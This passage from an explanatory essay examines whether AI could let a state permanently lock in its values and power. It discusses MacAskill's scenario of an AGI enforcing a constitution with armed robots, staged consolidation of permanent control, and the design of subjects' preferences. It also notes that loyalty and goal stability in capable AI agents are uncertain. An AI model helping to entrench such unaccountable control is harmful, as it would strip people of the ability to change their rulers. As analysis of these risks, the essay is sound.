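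Modern surveillance has not prevented protests in China. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in a locked-down city, crowds in many places demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. The government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks, though the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. Surveillance did help police to trace and punish protesters afterwards, partly through phone data. It would be much more dangerous in combination with armed machines, because the government would no longer depend on soldiers, who have refused to fire in past revolutions.

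### Change over time

Lock-in occurs when a set of values or institutions becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that this is possible. People die and their successors reinterpret what they wanted, but computers can store a goal exactly and repair damage by comparing copies. They concluded that institutions run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

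In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant state might preserve its constitution. The state would train an AGI to enforce it, give that AGI authority over armed robots, and store copies of the AGI in several places. As the working versions learned and changed, the state would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American Constitution means.

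Madison and Hamilton are an awkward choice. In 1791, four years after both signed the Constitution, they disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. Madison thought it did not, but as president in 1816 he signed a law creating one. A perfect copy of Madison made in 1791 would therefore have given different advice from one made in 1816.

MacAskill also argues that a government could reach permanent control in stages. If it secured its power for 10 years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. This works only if the chance of failure keeps falling. With a 10 percent chance of losing power in every period, the government has a 59 percent chance of surviving five periods and a 35 percent chance of surviving ten, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent but halves each period, its chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent.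 No large state has managed anything like this. MacAskill replies that past rulers grew old and faced foreign rivals and new inventions, and that advanced AI might deal with all of these problems.

A state would have to agree on its values before it could lock them in. American values have changed since Madison and Hamilton signed a Constitution that protected slavery. In Gallup's polls, American approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021. Republican and Democratic administrations now disagree about climate treaties, foreign aid and international courts, so the rules an American-led AI order enforced could depend on who was president when it began. Many Americans would fight hard to stop their opponents from making such rules permanent.

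This disagreement is an obstacle in a democracy, but a small group that had already seized power could ignore it. A constitution could also lock in only a procedure, such as regular elections, and let voters decide everything else as their views change. More people might accept this because it would preserve much less of the founders' morality.

Supporters of the lock-in idea disagree about how solid it is. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed it among the weakest parts of his case that this century could decide the distant future, and called his earlier discussion of it hand-wavy. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled in many of the technical steps, but did much less to settle whether a real government would take them or whether anyone can build an AGI that keeps its original goals while it learns.

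### Obedience without belief

Even a state that overcame all these limits might change what people do without changing what they think. In Arven, the invented country that passed an equal inheritance law in return for a loan, sons still got the whole farm in nine cases out of ten. An AI land registry could reject any transfer that left out a daughter. Recorded transfers would then follow the law almost everywhere, but some daughters might quietly hand their share back to their brothers, and half the adults could still think that daughters deserved nothing.

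Obedience sometimes turns into belief over a generation or more. West Germans slowly grew prouder of political institutions that began under occupation, and civil marriage became normal in Turkey decades after the law required it. But communism in eastern Europe collapsed soon after Moscow stopped enforcing it, even after four decades. AI can shift people's opinions on political issues, but nobody has shown that it can replace a religion or a view of the family.

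In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects a future dictatorship to solve this problem by designing its subjects' preferences. Most minds might be AI systems, whose makers could choose what they wanted, and parents or governments might be able to choose children's preferences too. On this view, nearly everyone would sincerely support the regime, so it would hardly need surveillance. Designing preferences may be possible for AI systems, although developers cannot yet give a model exactly the preferences they intend. It would do little to change the convictions of the billions of people already alive.

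With permanent enforcement, a rule's survival would also depend less on whether people believed in it. After 476, Roman law depended on lawyers choosing to use it, because no Roman governor remained in the West to enforce it. If AI police never left, Arven's inheritance law could last for centuries even if no village ever came to support it.

### Less need of others

Earlier powers often gave people rights because they needed something in return. Rome offered citizenship to provincials who served 25 years in its army. Britain let settlers elect governments partly because settlers were more willing to pay for governments they had chosen. In August 1917, while Indian soldiers were fighting for Britain in the First World War, the British government announced that it would gradually introduce self-government in India. After 1945 the United States wanted allies against the Soviet Union, so it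 listened to them more than a country that strong had to.

An AI-dominant state with its own robots and factories might not need foreign soldiers, taxpayers or allies. It would then have less reason to share its citizenship, teach its language or keep its promises. States that live on oil are a rough comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, possibly because rulers with oil money had less need to bargain with taxpayers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect, so the comparison is only suggestive.

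The state might therefore spread its values less than Rome or Britain did, because it had stopped caring what foreigners thought. Some of its leaders could still want to convert foreigners as an end in itself, as Christian emperors and British missionaries did. Others might think that foreigners with hostile beliefs could build dangerous weapons, and try to change those beliefs for safety. For now, American AI companies need foreign customers, which gives other countries some influence over them.

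| Limit | Weight in the past | How far AI could weaken it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on local people | Very heavy for Rome and Britain; the United States needed allied governments | A lot in office work; almost entirely if robots could police and fight | Whether other countries would let the machines in while they still had a choice |
| Weak oversight of distant agents | Heavy, even after the telegraph | A lot for routine orders | Whether highly capable agents would stay loyal, since copies could all fail together |
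| Resistance | Heavy in places, though Rome and Britain crushed most revolts | Partly with surveillance; much further with armed machines | How much hidden resentment would build up, and how people would react to foreign surveillance |
| Change over time | Decisive for Rome and Britain | Perhaps almost entirely, in theory | Whether an AGI could keep its goals, and whether a divided state could agree on them |
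| Obedience without belief | Heavy for all three powers | Little on present evidence | Whether decades of enforced habit or daily AI use would change convictions |
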